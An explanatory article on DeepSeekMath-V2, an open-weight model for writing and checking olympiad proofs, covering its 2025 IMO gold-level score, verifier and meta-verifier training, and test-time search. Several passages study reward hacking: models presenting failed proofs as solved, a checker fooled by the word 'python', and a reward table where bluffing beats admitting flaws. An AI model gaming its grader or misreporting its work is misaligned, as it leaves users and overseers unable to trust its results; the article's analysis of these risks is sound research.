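# DeepSeekMath-V2: an open-weight model with gold-level Olympiad proofs, and what it meant for AI forecasts

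## The Olympiad, the closed models of July 2025 and the open release of November

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a large language model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose and checks them for mistakes. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released it on 27 November 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. DeepSeek reported a gold-level score on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported scores at that level in July, using models they had not released.

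Researchers and forecasters had bet on when a machine would reach gold level at the Olympiad. Some of the bets depend on whether the system is open, when its developers finished it, and how long it may work, so the rules of the contest and the exact contents of the release matter.

### How the contest works

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959, and each country may send up to six students. Its *Regulations* set two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. Contestants may use pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. They hand in written proofs, and an answer without a proof earns little. The team's own leaders and a separate group of coordinators mark each proof independently against an agreed scheme, then meet to settle on a whole number of points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42.

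The score needed for gold depends on how difficult the papers are, because normally at most half the contestants get a medal, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* list the gold cut-off as 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, when 72 of 630 contestants won gold.

The 2025 gold cutoff of 35 points equals five perfect solutions and nothing for the sixth problem. A system that solves only five problems therefore has no margin, and losing one point would drop it to silver unless it earned a point on the sixth. Only 26 students scored above 35, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), which leaves 46 of the 72 gold medalists on exactly that score.

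### Right answers and right proofs

Language models had first become good at a different kind of contest. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives high-school students three hours for 15 questions, each with a single number as its answer. This format suits reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to earn more. With a final-answer reward, a program compares the model's last number with the known solution, so nobody has to read the reasoning.

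*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, credits this method with taking models from poor to near-perfect results on AIME and a similar contest, HMMT, within a year. It gives two reasons why the method does not carry over to proofs. A model can reach the right number through bad logic or errors that happen to cancel and still receive the full reward, and many proof problems have no number to compare.

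Both difficulties show up in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for which students qualify partly through AIME. Its first problem asks for a proof that a certain threshold $N$ exists, so there is nothing for an answer-checking program to match. Its fifth problem does have an answer. Take the $n+1$ numbers in row $n$ of Pascal's triangle, raise each to the power $k$, and average the results:

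$$A_k(n)=\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k+\binom{n}{1}^k+\cdots+\binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1}.$$

The task is to find which positive whole numbers $k$ make this average a whole number in every row from $n=1$ on. Trying $n=2$ gives $(2^k+2)/3$, which is an integer only when $k$ is even. A solver who tests a few more small cases will correctly guess "all even $k$", and a final-answer reward would give that guess full credit. A complete solution must also prove that every even $k$ works for every $n$, which testing small cases cannot do.

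Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the six USAMO problems to eleven reasoning models, four attempts each, and had former olympiad contestants grade the proofs on the usual seven-point scale. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or less. On the fifth problem, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. One model, QwQ, correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards the boxed answer. The graders also found that models often checked a pattern in small cases and then asserted it in general, which loses no points when only the final answer is graded.

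More worrying for anyone who wanted to use these proofs, the models almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems, which explains part of this collapse. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts, allows a cleaner comparison because it includes problems where the same attempt can be graded both on its final answer and as a proof. OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be correct, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8%. Such a large difference between models trained at about the same time suggests that the gap came from how developers trained them and was not a fixed limit of language models. Later results support this, with *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the evaluation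 project MathArena, reporting 98% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USAMO.

The obvious fix is to reward the proof instead of the answer, but that requires grading an enormous number of proofs. Petrov and colleagues tried using language models as graders, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. Two of the three, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. The third, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured answers from OpenAI's own models. DeepSeek set out to train a better grader.

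### Formal proofs and the silver of 2024

Another way around the grading problem is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Every step must then follow from earlier ones by explicit rules, and a small program checks that it does. A proof that passes is correct, as long as the formal statement expresses the original problem. With a natural-language proof, the kind students write, a reader has to judge whether each step holds and whether the writer has skipped something important.

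Google DeepMind used formal proofs at the 2024 IMO. Its AlphaProof system combined a language model with the learning algorithm previously used to master chess and Go. A version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, first translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement in Lean, and trained on every proof that passed Lean's checker so that it could prove harder statements. The checker verified whole proofs automatically, as answer-matching verifies final answers on AIME. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry.

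Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of that year, which only five contestants had solved. But the systems did not work under contest conditions, since experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand. One solution then took minutes and others took up to three days, during which AlphaProof kept training itself on variations of the contest problems.

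Formal training also had little human-written material to draw on. There is far more mathematics in ordinary prose, which is the main attraction of the natural-language route. However, DeepMind said in the same announcement that natural-language models produce plausible steps that are wrong. A year later, both routes were producing results. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a formal system, solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO. They expect better informal reasoning to help formal provers too, by supplying ideas for the formal proof to spell out.

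### Two scores of 35 in July 2025

The 2025 contest took place in July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. On 19 July the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold level. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei's description of the conditions: the model worked from the official problem statements in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in natural language. Three former IMO medalists graded the proofs and gave full marks on five problems, for a total of 35 points. This was a marked change from the USAMO results of a few months before. The model offered no solution to the sixth problem, which Wei told Scientific American was a sign of progress because the model had in effect recognised that it did not know.

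Two days later Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several approaches in parallel and combines them, had solved the same five problems and scored 35 points. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), the model worked from the official problem statements and produced prose proofs within the 4.5-hour limit, without the hand translation used in 2024. DeepMind had prepared it for the IMO with extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, access to a curated set of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. OpenAI's team stressed that its own methods were general-purpose.

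The grading also differed. DeepMind had entered through an official arrangement, and IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they used for students. The IMO's president called them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not entered. Its three medalists graded its proofs instead. This difference probably matters little for the correctness of the proofs, because both companies posted them and any mathematician can read them. But the IMO stated that it had reviewed only the submitted answers, not DeepMind's system or process, so the evidence that either company kept to the time limit is its own account.

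Neither model was available to the public at the time. DeepMind planned to give a version to selected testers, including mathematicians, and later to subscribers to its most expensive tier. The OpenAI researchers said the new capabilities were not in GPT-5, the company's next main model.

Models already available to the public did worse on the same problems, though perhaps not by as much as the announcements suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes MathArena's test of models released before the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, but even with the best of four attempts it fully solved only one problem, of medium difficulty, and fell well short of gold. On the day of DeepMind's announcement, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that the same model had solved five problems when they used a procedure that made it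 check and revise its own solutions. The model apparently already had much of the ability it had seemed to lack, but needed more computation and a way to catch mistakes.

The public could send questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google kept the weights private. Outsiders therefore could not keep a copy of the model, inspect it or train it further, and Google could change or withdraw it at any time. All the language models with reported gold-level results in July were closed in this sense.

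### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeekMath-V2 appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on 27 November 2025. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, noted the same day that a field so far dominated by OpenAI's and DeepMind's proprietary models now had an open-weight entry, with 685 billion parameters in 689 gigabytes of files. (A configuration file in the repository is labelled 671B. The larger count probably includes an auxiliary module found in DeepSeek's models of this family.) The files do not fit in the memory of eight 80-gigabyte AI chips, so running the model takes a powerful server. A university group or a small company can rent one and run the model without DeepSeek's permission.

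DeepSeek built the model from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, one of its general-purpose language models, by training it both to write proofs and to find faults in them. Like the OpenAI and DeepMind models of July, it works entirely in natural language, and no proof assistant checks its output.

The model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek Math V2*, applies the Apache 2.0 licence to both the repository and the weights. This permissive licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, as long as users keep the licence and copyright notices.

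DeepSeek published the weights along with a small folder of scripts for running the model, which convert the weights, define the architecture and generate text. The paper describes the training procedure, including the reward formulas, and its appendix contains the prompts for writing and grading proofs. The model card has no downloads for the training problems, the scores that human experts gave to sample proofs, or the training code.

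Shao and colleagues write that they "open source DeepSeekMath-V2 and our training methodology". They released the methodology as a written description. "Open weights" is the more exact term for the release, and a bet that requires an "open-source" system could resolve differently depending on what the people who wrote it meant by the term. Outsiders can run the model on new problems, study it and build on it, which nobody outside the two companies could do with the gold-level models of July. Retraining it from the same base would mean collecting new problems and paying experts to grade proofs again. Outsiders also can't check whether the training data includes the 2025 IMO problems, which had been public for four months when the model came out.

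## How the verifier and the generator were trained

DeepSeekMath-V2 serves as both verifier and generator. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. The generator writes proofs and receives the verifier's score as its reward, so the verifier was trained first.

### Problems, draft proofs and expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. They favoured problems from olympiads, from national team selection tests, and from after 2010 that explicitly require a proof. A variant of an earlier DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, wrote draft proofs. It had no special training to write proofs, and its drafts were short and error-prone, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds.

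Mathematicians then scored a random sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or severe gap got 0. The verifier had to learn to predict these scores from the problem and the proof, without the correct solution that Petrov and colleagues had given their model graders.

### The verifier's reward and its loophole

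For each proof, the verifier writes an analysis and ends with a score $s'$. Its first reward compared this with the expert's score $s$:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr).$$

The format term is 1 if the response contains the required phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier gets 1 point for a score of 0, half a point for 0.5, and no points for 1.

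The formula doesn't account for the verifier's reasons for its score. Suppose the third step of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the expert gave the proof 0. A verifier that misses this error, objects to a correct second step and gives 0 still earns the full reward, even though its objection wouldn't help anyone repair the proof.

Verifiers often reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, then asked eleven models to judge the proofs. On average, the models rejected about 57% of the invalid proofs, but only 45% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. About a fifth of the correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete reason.

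*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes another way to train a verifier, which keeps the reward for the verdict and adds a second language model to judge the fluency of the analysis. This probably discourages garbled reasoning, but a fluent analysis can still report a fault that does not exist.

### The meta-verifier

DeepSeek's remedy was to grade the analyses as well. Experts scored a set of them 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. DeepSeek used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges the verifier's analysis of a proof, and multiplied its quality score into the verifier's reward:

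$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

In the example above, the invented objection now gets a score of 0. DeepSeek trained the final verifier to grade both proofs and analyses.

On proofs held back from training, the mean quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores did not change. The meta-verifier produced these quality scores and also supplied the reward, so some of the rise could reflect habits that it wrongly accepts. Shao and colleagues give no expert scores for the same analyses.

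The meta-verifier also catches only faults that the verifier wrongly reports. Under its prompt, it must accept any analysis that reports no faults, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. A missed flaw therefore lowers the verifier's reward only through the score term.

Shao and colleagues do not compare how many flawed proofs verifiers catch when trained with and without this term. Kong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a much smaller model. Before training, it caught 51.6% of the invalid proofs. Training on the verdict alone raised this to 67.3%, and rewarding the reasons too raised it to 72.1%, with almost the same share of valid proofs accepted. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference between the two training methods amounts to a handful of proofs. Their meta-verifier also had an easier task than DeepSeek's, because it could compare each analysis with an expert's.

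### The generator's reward

DeepSeek could have trained the generator on the verifier's score alone. But when the researchers asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made it add a self-analysis $Z$, with its own score $s'$, and rewarded both parts:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

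Here $R_Y$ equals $s$, the verifier's score for the proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$ is the quality score for the self-analysis. No expert takes part at this stage.

The generator's prompt contains the marking rules and a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" How reliably cheating is caught and penalized depends on the verifier. Shao and colleagues do not calculate when honesty earns a higher reward than cheating, but simple arithmetic with their formulas shows when it does.

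Assume the format is right and the self-analysis gets a quality score of 1. A correct proof that both the generator and the verifier score 1 earns $0.76+0.24=1$. For a fatally flawed proof, let $p$ be the probability that the verifier misses the flaw and scores it 1.

| Generator's score for its own flawed proof | Reward if the verifier catches the flaw | Reward if the verifier misses it | Average reward |
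|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bluffing) | 0 | 1 | $p$ |
| 0 (admitting) | 0.24 | 0.76 | $0.24+0.52p$ |

Admitting the flaw earns a higher reward than bluffing only when $p$ is below one half. At $p=0.1$, admitting earns 0.29 and bluffing earns 0.10, while at $p=0.7$ they earn 0.60 and 0.70. Changing the self-analysis weight from 0.24 would not move this threshold. With a weight of $\beta$, the advantage of admitting is $\beta(1-2p)$, so a larger weight strengthens the incentive to admit when $p$ is below one half and the incentive to bluff when it is above.

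The assumption about quality scores also overstates the reward for honesty. The meta-verifier should automatically pass a bluff, which reports no faults, whereas an admission has to describe a real fault. If admissions get an average quality score of $q$, the threshold falls to $q/(1+q)$, which is one third when $q=0.5$.

The outcome then depends on $p$, the share of flawed proofs from the current generator that the verifier misses, which Shao and colleagues do not report. Tests of other verifiers suggest that $p$ can exceed one half. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that stronger generators make errors harder to detect. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong solutions to maths problems from a weak generator but 17% of those from a stronger one, so $p$ was 0.32 and 0.83. In Kong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 missed 27% of the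 invalid proofs at its highest reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed 62%.

DeepSeek trained its verifier to judge proofs, so its $p$ on olympiad proofs may well have been much lower. Kong and colleagues had also picked proofs that were hard to judge. Still, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models on USAMO proofs with inserted errors. Their agreement with expert graders fell short of expert level.

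### What a generator learns from the verifier's mistakes

The kind of mistake a verifier makes matters as well as the number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers in reinforcement learning. If a verifier's errors are random, and it accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad responses and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, the learning signal is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. As long as this factor is positive, the errors mostly just slow training down.

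A mistake that the generator can provoke is far more dangerous, because training then rewards provoking it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. In another, researchers trained a model against a verifier of individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, because the model had partly learned how to word its reasoning to score well.

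A stronger verifier reduces reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with a weak and a strong grader on tasks that included medical questions. With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising, but scores from a panel of stronger models rose much less. The model's score on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the benchmark score kept rising to the end of the run.

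There is less evidence on proofs, but it is more reassuring. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate about 7,500 DeepSeekMath-V2 proofs, then used reinforcement learning with a language model as grader. Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, their grader had a detailed marking scheme for each problem. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the ProofBench benchmark from 33% to 45%. An experienced human evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear attempts to exploit the grader. But the evaluator was checking the grades Gemini 3 Pro gave in the final tests, and a different, weaker model had supplied the training reward.

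In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved verifiers' scores on measures of proof judging but not their precision on problems with a final answer. They concluded that current models often reward a solution's style or procedure over its validity.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) reused DeepSeek's reward but removed the self-analysis term, giving the proof score a weight of 1 and the self-analysis score a weight of 0. Their trained version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 180 of 210 points on 30 difficult problems, compared with 162 for the model they started from. Both versions also checked and revised their own proofs. The proof reward alone is therefore enough to produce a substantial gain, but how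 much the self-analysis term would have added is still unknown.

### Labels without experts

As the generator improves, the flaws in its proofs become subtler and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Expert scoring is slow, so DeepSeek automated it:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes $m$ meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
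3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In the remaining cases DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. It relies on repeated analyses to find subtle flaws. If each analysis has a 0.2 probability of finding a flaw, the probability that at least one of eight independent analyses finds it is $1-0.8^8\approx 0.83$. The other 17% of such proofs get a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept them. Raising $k$ does not reduce this share, because it only causes more of the detected cases to be discarded or sent to an expert.

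Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested whether checking a proof several times helps. Rejecting a proof when any check reported a flaw worked steadily better as they added checks, while majority voting barely helped. They also reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had marked correct. Of the reported errors, 9 were critical, 9 were minor and 2 were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense, so a weak verifier needs something like DeepSeek's meta-checks to filter its objections. The 9 critical errors also show that expert labels are imperfect.

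The figure of 0.83 depends on the analyses being independent. Suppose instead that half of the flawed proofs contain a kind of error that the verifier never notices, and that each analysis catches the flaws in the other half with probability 0.4. The average chance of catching a flawed proof is still 0.2, but eight analyses now catch only 49% of them, and no number of analyses can catch more than half. Unanimous approval is then weak evidence that a proof is correct, because every analysis misses the same kind of error.

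Language models share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Neither study used mathematical proofs. Both used panels of different models, whereas DeepSeek's $n$ analyses all come from one model, so their errors are probably more alike.

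Moshkov and colleagues found the same problem in proofs. Three versions of Nemotron gave one flawed proof full marks in all 24 of their judgments, although an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. At the 2026 IMO, both the team's own verifier and a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored the submitted proofs at about 32 points. The official graders gave 30, and the whole difference came from two problems that both the verifier and the jury had scored too high.

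Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figures. The most useful figure would be how often an expert reading afresh finds a flaw in a proof automatically labeled 1.

### Alternating between the two roles

In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier first, then started the generator from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs. Before the next round, it fine-tuned a single model on selected outputs to combine both abilities, and trained the next verifier from that model. Results from Kong and colleagues suggest that repeatedly training for both writing and checking proofs was worthwhile. They found that GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs, yet such errors accounted for 88% of the invalid proofs it accepted.

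The algorithm throughout was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced with an earlier maths model in 2024. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group. In its standard form, each response gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)},$$

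with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Because of this comparison, the effect of an honest failure's reward depends on the other attempts in its group. Suppose that, of four attempts at a problem, a correct proof earns 1, an honest failure earns 0.24, and the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.31, so the honest failure falls slightly below it and becomes a little less likely. If no attempt succeeds and the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, the honest failure has an advantage of 1.7, about the same as the correct proof had in the first group. If DeepSeek used the standard form, the generator learned most from the self-analysis term on problems it could not yet solve.

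Shao and colleagues leave out much of what someone would need to repeat the training, including the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$, the number of proofs and analyses that experts scored, the number of rounds, and the computing power used. They also report no ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time), so the separate contributions of the meta-verifier, the self-analysis reward and the automatic labels are unknown. DeepSeek reused techniques from the paper in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a general-purpose model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), but that does not show which techniques mattered.

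Qu and colleagues call the method expensive and hard to reproduce, saying that the training data and reward functions are missing and that several stages need human judgments. Their complaint about the reward functions is only partly fair, because the released model can grade proofs.

Moshkov and colleagues have since published a partial substitute for DeepSeek's training data. It contains 414,890 examples, including 236,360 gradings of proofs and 52,016 assessments of gradings or self-evaluations. They also released their training code and 9,597 problems for reinforcement learning. The later DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the proofs, and models graded them, whereas DeepSeek had started with gradings by experts. A verifier trained on this data may miss the same errors those models miss.

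## How the model searched for proofs, and what its scores show

The released model can write a proof, list its faults and score it. DeepSeek's best results come from repeating these steps many times on each problem, so those results reflect a large amount of test-time compute (computation spent on a problem after training) as well as training.

### Revising one proof at a time

The model can produce at most 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, in one attempt. On hard problems, the generator often found a gap in its proof but had too few tokens left to fix it. Shao and colleagues therefore fed the proof and the generator's self-analysis back to it and prompted it for a better version. They repeated this process, called sequential refinement, until the generator gave its own proof a score of 1 or had made seven revisions.

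DeepSeek tested the procedure on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the pool that year's contest problems came from, with 32 separate threads per problem. The average final proof improved substantially as DeepSeek allowed more revisions. Selecting only the proof that the generator itself had scored highest on each problem gave even better results.

The evidence does not fully support Shao and colleagues' conclusion that the generator can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones, because this test judged proofs by a majority vote of 32 analyses from DeepSeek's own verifier. The generator started from the verifier's weights and learned from its scores, so the two would probably both accept some flawed proofs.

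### The large search

For the contest problems DeepSeek used a much bigger procedure, with the final generator doing both the writing and the checking:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof.
2. The search selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each selected proof with 8 of its analyses, chosen at random but with priority for those that report a fault.
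4. The model writes one revised proof for each of the 512 pairs, and these join the pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

Sixteen full rounds would produce $64+16\times 512=8{,}256$ proofs for one problem, and 528,384 analyses if every proof gets 64. (Counting the initial batch as the first of the 16 rounds lowers the totals to 7,744 and 495,616.) The paper gives the number of analyses only for the initial proofs, but a revised proof can end the search only by passing 64 checks, so revised proofs probably get 64 analyses too. The actual totals could be lower, because a program could abandon a proof after a few bad verdicts, and easy problems should finish in the first round or two.

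If each analysis took 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, DeepSeek's search would generate at most about 5 billion tokens per problem. Nvidia's entry at the 2026 IMO used a search modelled on DeepSeek's, and Moshkov and colleagues report that it generated 2.31 billion tokens across all six problems. Its limit was much lower, at 1,728 proofs and 27,648 judgments per problem.

Requiring all 64 analyses to find no faults works only if the verifier rarely reports faults that don't exist. If each analysis independently has a 1% chance of reporting a fault in a correct proof, the proof passes with probability $0.99^{64}\approx 0.53$. At 5%, the probability falls to 0.04. This is one reason DeepSeek needed the meta-verifier, which penalised false reports of faults during training.

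Even a strict rule can accept a bad proof when the search is this large. If each analysis has a one-in-ten chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it about once in 850 tries. Among 8,000 proofs with such flaws, about nine would pass. Because the search stops at the first proof that passes the verifier, it can select for proofs whose errors the verifier misses, so the final proofs need a human reader.

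Nvidia's team measured the trade-off on 300 proofs, using a jury of outside models to decide which were correct. When a proof needed 16 clean judgments out of 16, only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs passed, but 81% of the correct ones failed. When it needed 14 out of 16, 17% of the incorrect proofs passed. The strict rule was worth using despite rejecting so many correct proofs, because a correct proof that fails stays in the pool for later rounds, while accepting an incorrect one ends the search.

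Shao and colleagues don't say in which round each problem was solved, but Nvidia's experiments give some idea of what the rounds contribute. On 30 hard problems, Nvidia's best single model had an accepted proof for 7 after the first round and for 23 after the eighth. Writing more first drafts helped much less. Doubling them from 128 to 256 per problem raised the jury's total from 135 to 139 points out of 210, whereas using about the same number of tokens for drafts from a second, differently trained version of the model raised it to 159. Because DeepSeek used one model for everything, it may therefore have failed to solve some problems that a mix of models would have solved.

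### The scores and who gave them

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, 6 problems | 35 of 42 points; problems 1 to 5 solved | DeepSeek's experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | 73.8%; four solved, part of a fifth | DeepSeek's experts |
| Putnam 2024, 12 problems | 118 of 120 points | DeepSeek's experts |
| IMO-ProofBench basic, 30 problems | 99.0% | DeepSeek's experts |
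| IMO-ProofBench advanced, 30 problems | 61.9% | DeepSeek's experts |
| In-house problems, 91 | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | DeepSeek's verifier |
| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rise with more revisions | DeepSeek's verifier |

The comparison on the in-house problems deserves the least weight because DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI and Google, had trained its generator to satisfy the verifier that graded the test.

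Human experts graded the contest proofs. This is much better evidence, although the experts worked for DeepSeek. Their affiliation matters most for the IMO result, which was exactly at the gold cutoff. The Chinese olympiad result also counts as gold level, and its 73.8% corresponds to four full solutions and three-sevenths of the marks for a fifth problem.

On the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, the model scored 118 out of 120. It solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and lost two points for minor errors on the other. The best human score was 90, but human contestants have six hours for the whole exam, and DeepSeek states no time limit for its search.

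All of these contest problems were public before DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included some of the solutions. Its failure on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO is mild evidence against this, since a model that simply reproduced published proofs should have solved that problem too. The task was to find the fewest rectangular tiles needed to leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. The OpenAI and DeepMind models had also failed to solve it. Memorized solutions could still have helped DeepSeekMath-V2 with the easier problems.

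IMO-ProofBench is a better test in this respect. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published it in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, in the same month that DeepSeek released its model. Its advanced set has 18 new problems by IMO medalists, six altered problems from the 2024 IMO and six from the 2025 USAMO. Each problem is worth 7 points, so DeepSeek's 61.9% is 130 points out of 210. DeepMind's gold-level model scored 65.7%, or 138 points. The eight-point gap is little more than one problem, and two different groups of experts did the grading, so it is a poor basis for ranking the two systems. On the basic set, DeepSeek scored 99.0% and DeepMind's model scored 89.0%.

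DeepSeekMath-V2's lead over earlier open models, the best of which had scored 7.1% on the advanced set, is far too large for differences in grading to explain. Some of that lead must come from the search, because DeepMind's experts had mostly graded ordinary responses from the other models.

The ProofBench results also show that a score on one olympiad is a poor measure of general olympiad ability. Huang and Yang's procedure for Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, as many as DeepMind's model, but it got 24.8% on the advanced set when Luong and colleagues ran it. DeepSeek's 61.9% on the advanced set is therefore stronger evidence of general ability than its 35 points at the IMO.

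Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own proof. If this holds up, the model is a large practical improvement on those of early 2025, which presented nearly every failed proof as a success.

### How far the conditions matter

When the first gold-level results came out in July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating AI ability as a single quantity. He imagined an IMO team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, or lets the whole team work on one problem together. The leader might also submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none is good enough. Students who would miss bronze under the normal rules might win gold under some of these conditions. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing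 AI models with each other, or with human contestants, when the teams behind the models have chosen their own test conditions.

DeepSeek's search changes the conditions in several of these ways. The model writes up to thousands of drafts, uses criticism of earlier drafts to write later ones, and submits the best. The main difference from Tao's example is that the model, rather than a human team leader, chooses which draft to submit.

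One reply to Tao is that test conditions matter a lot for ranking models but much less for establishing whether a machine can produce such proofs without human help. A correct proof is correct however many failed drafts came before it, so the number of drafts affects only how much computation it takes.

Experiments under different conditions support both sides. Huang and Yang's later paper, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored between 21% and 38% on the 2025 IMO when the researchers picked the best of 32 attempts. With repeated checking and revision, each model solved five problems. Comparing one model's best-of-32 score with another's score after revision would therefore be badly misleading. But the procedure didn't retrain any of the models, which supports the reply. Epoch AI had also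 noted that models available in March 2025 had much of what they needed to solve USAMO problems they were failing.

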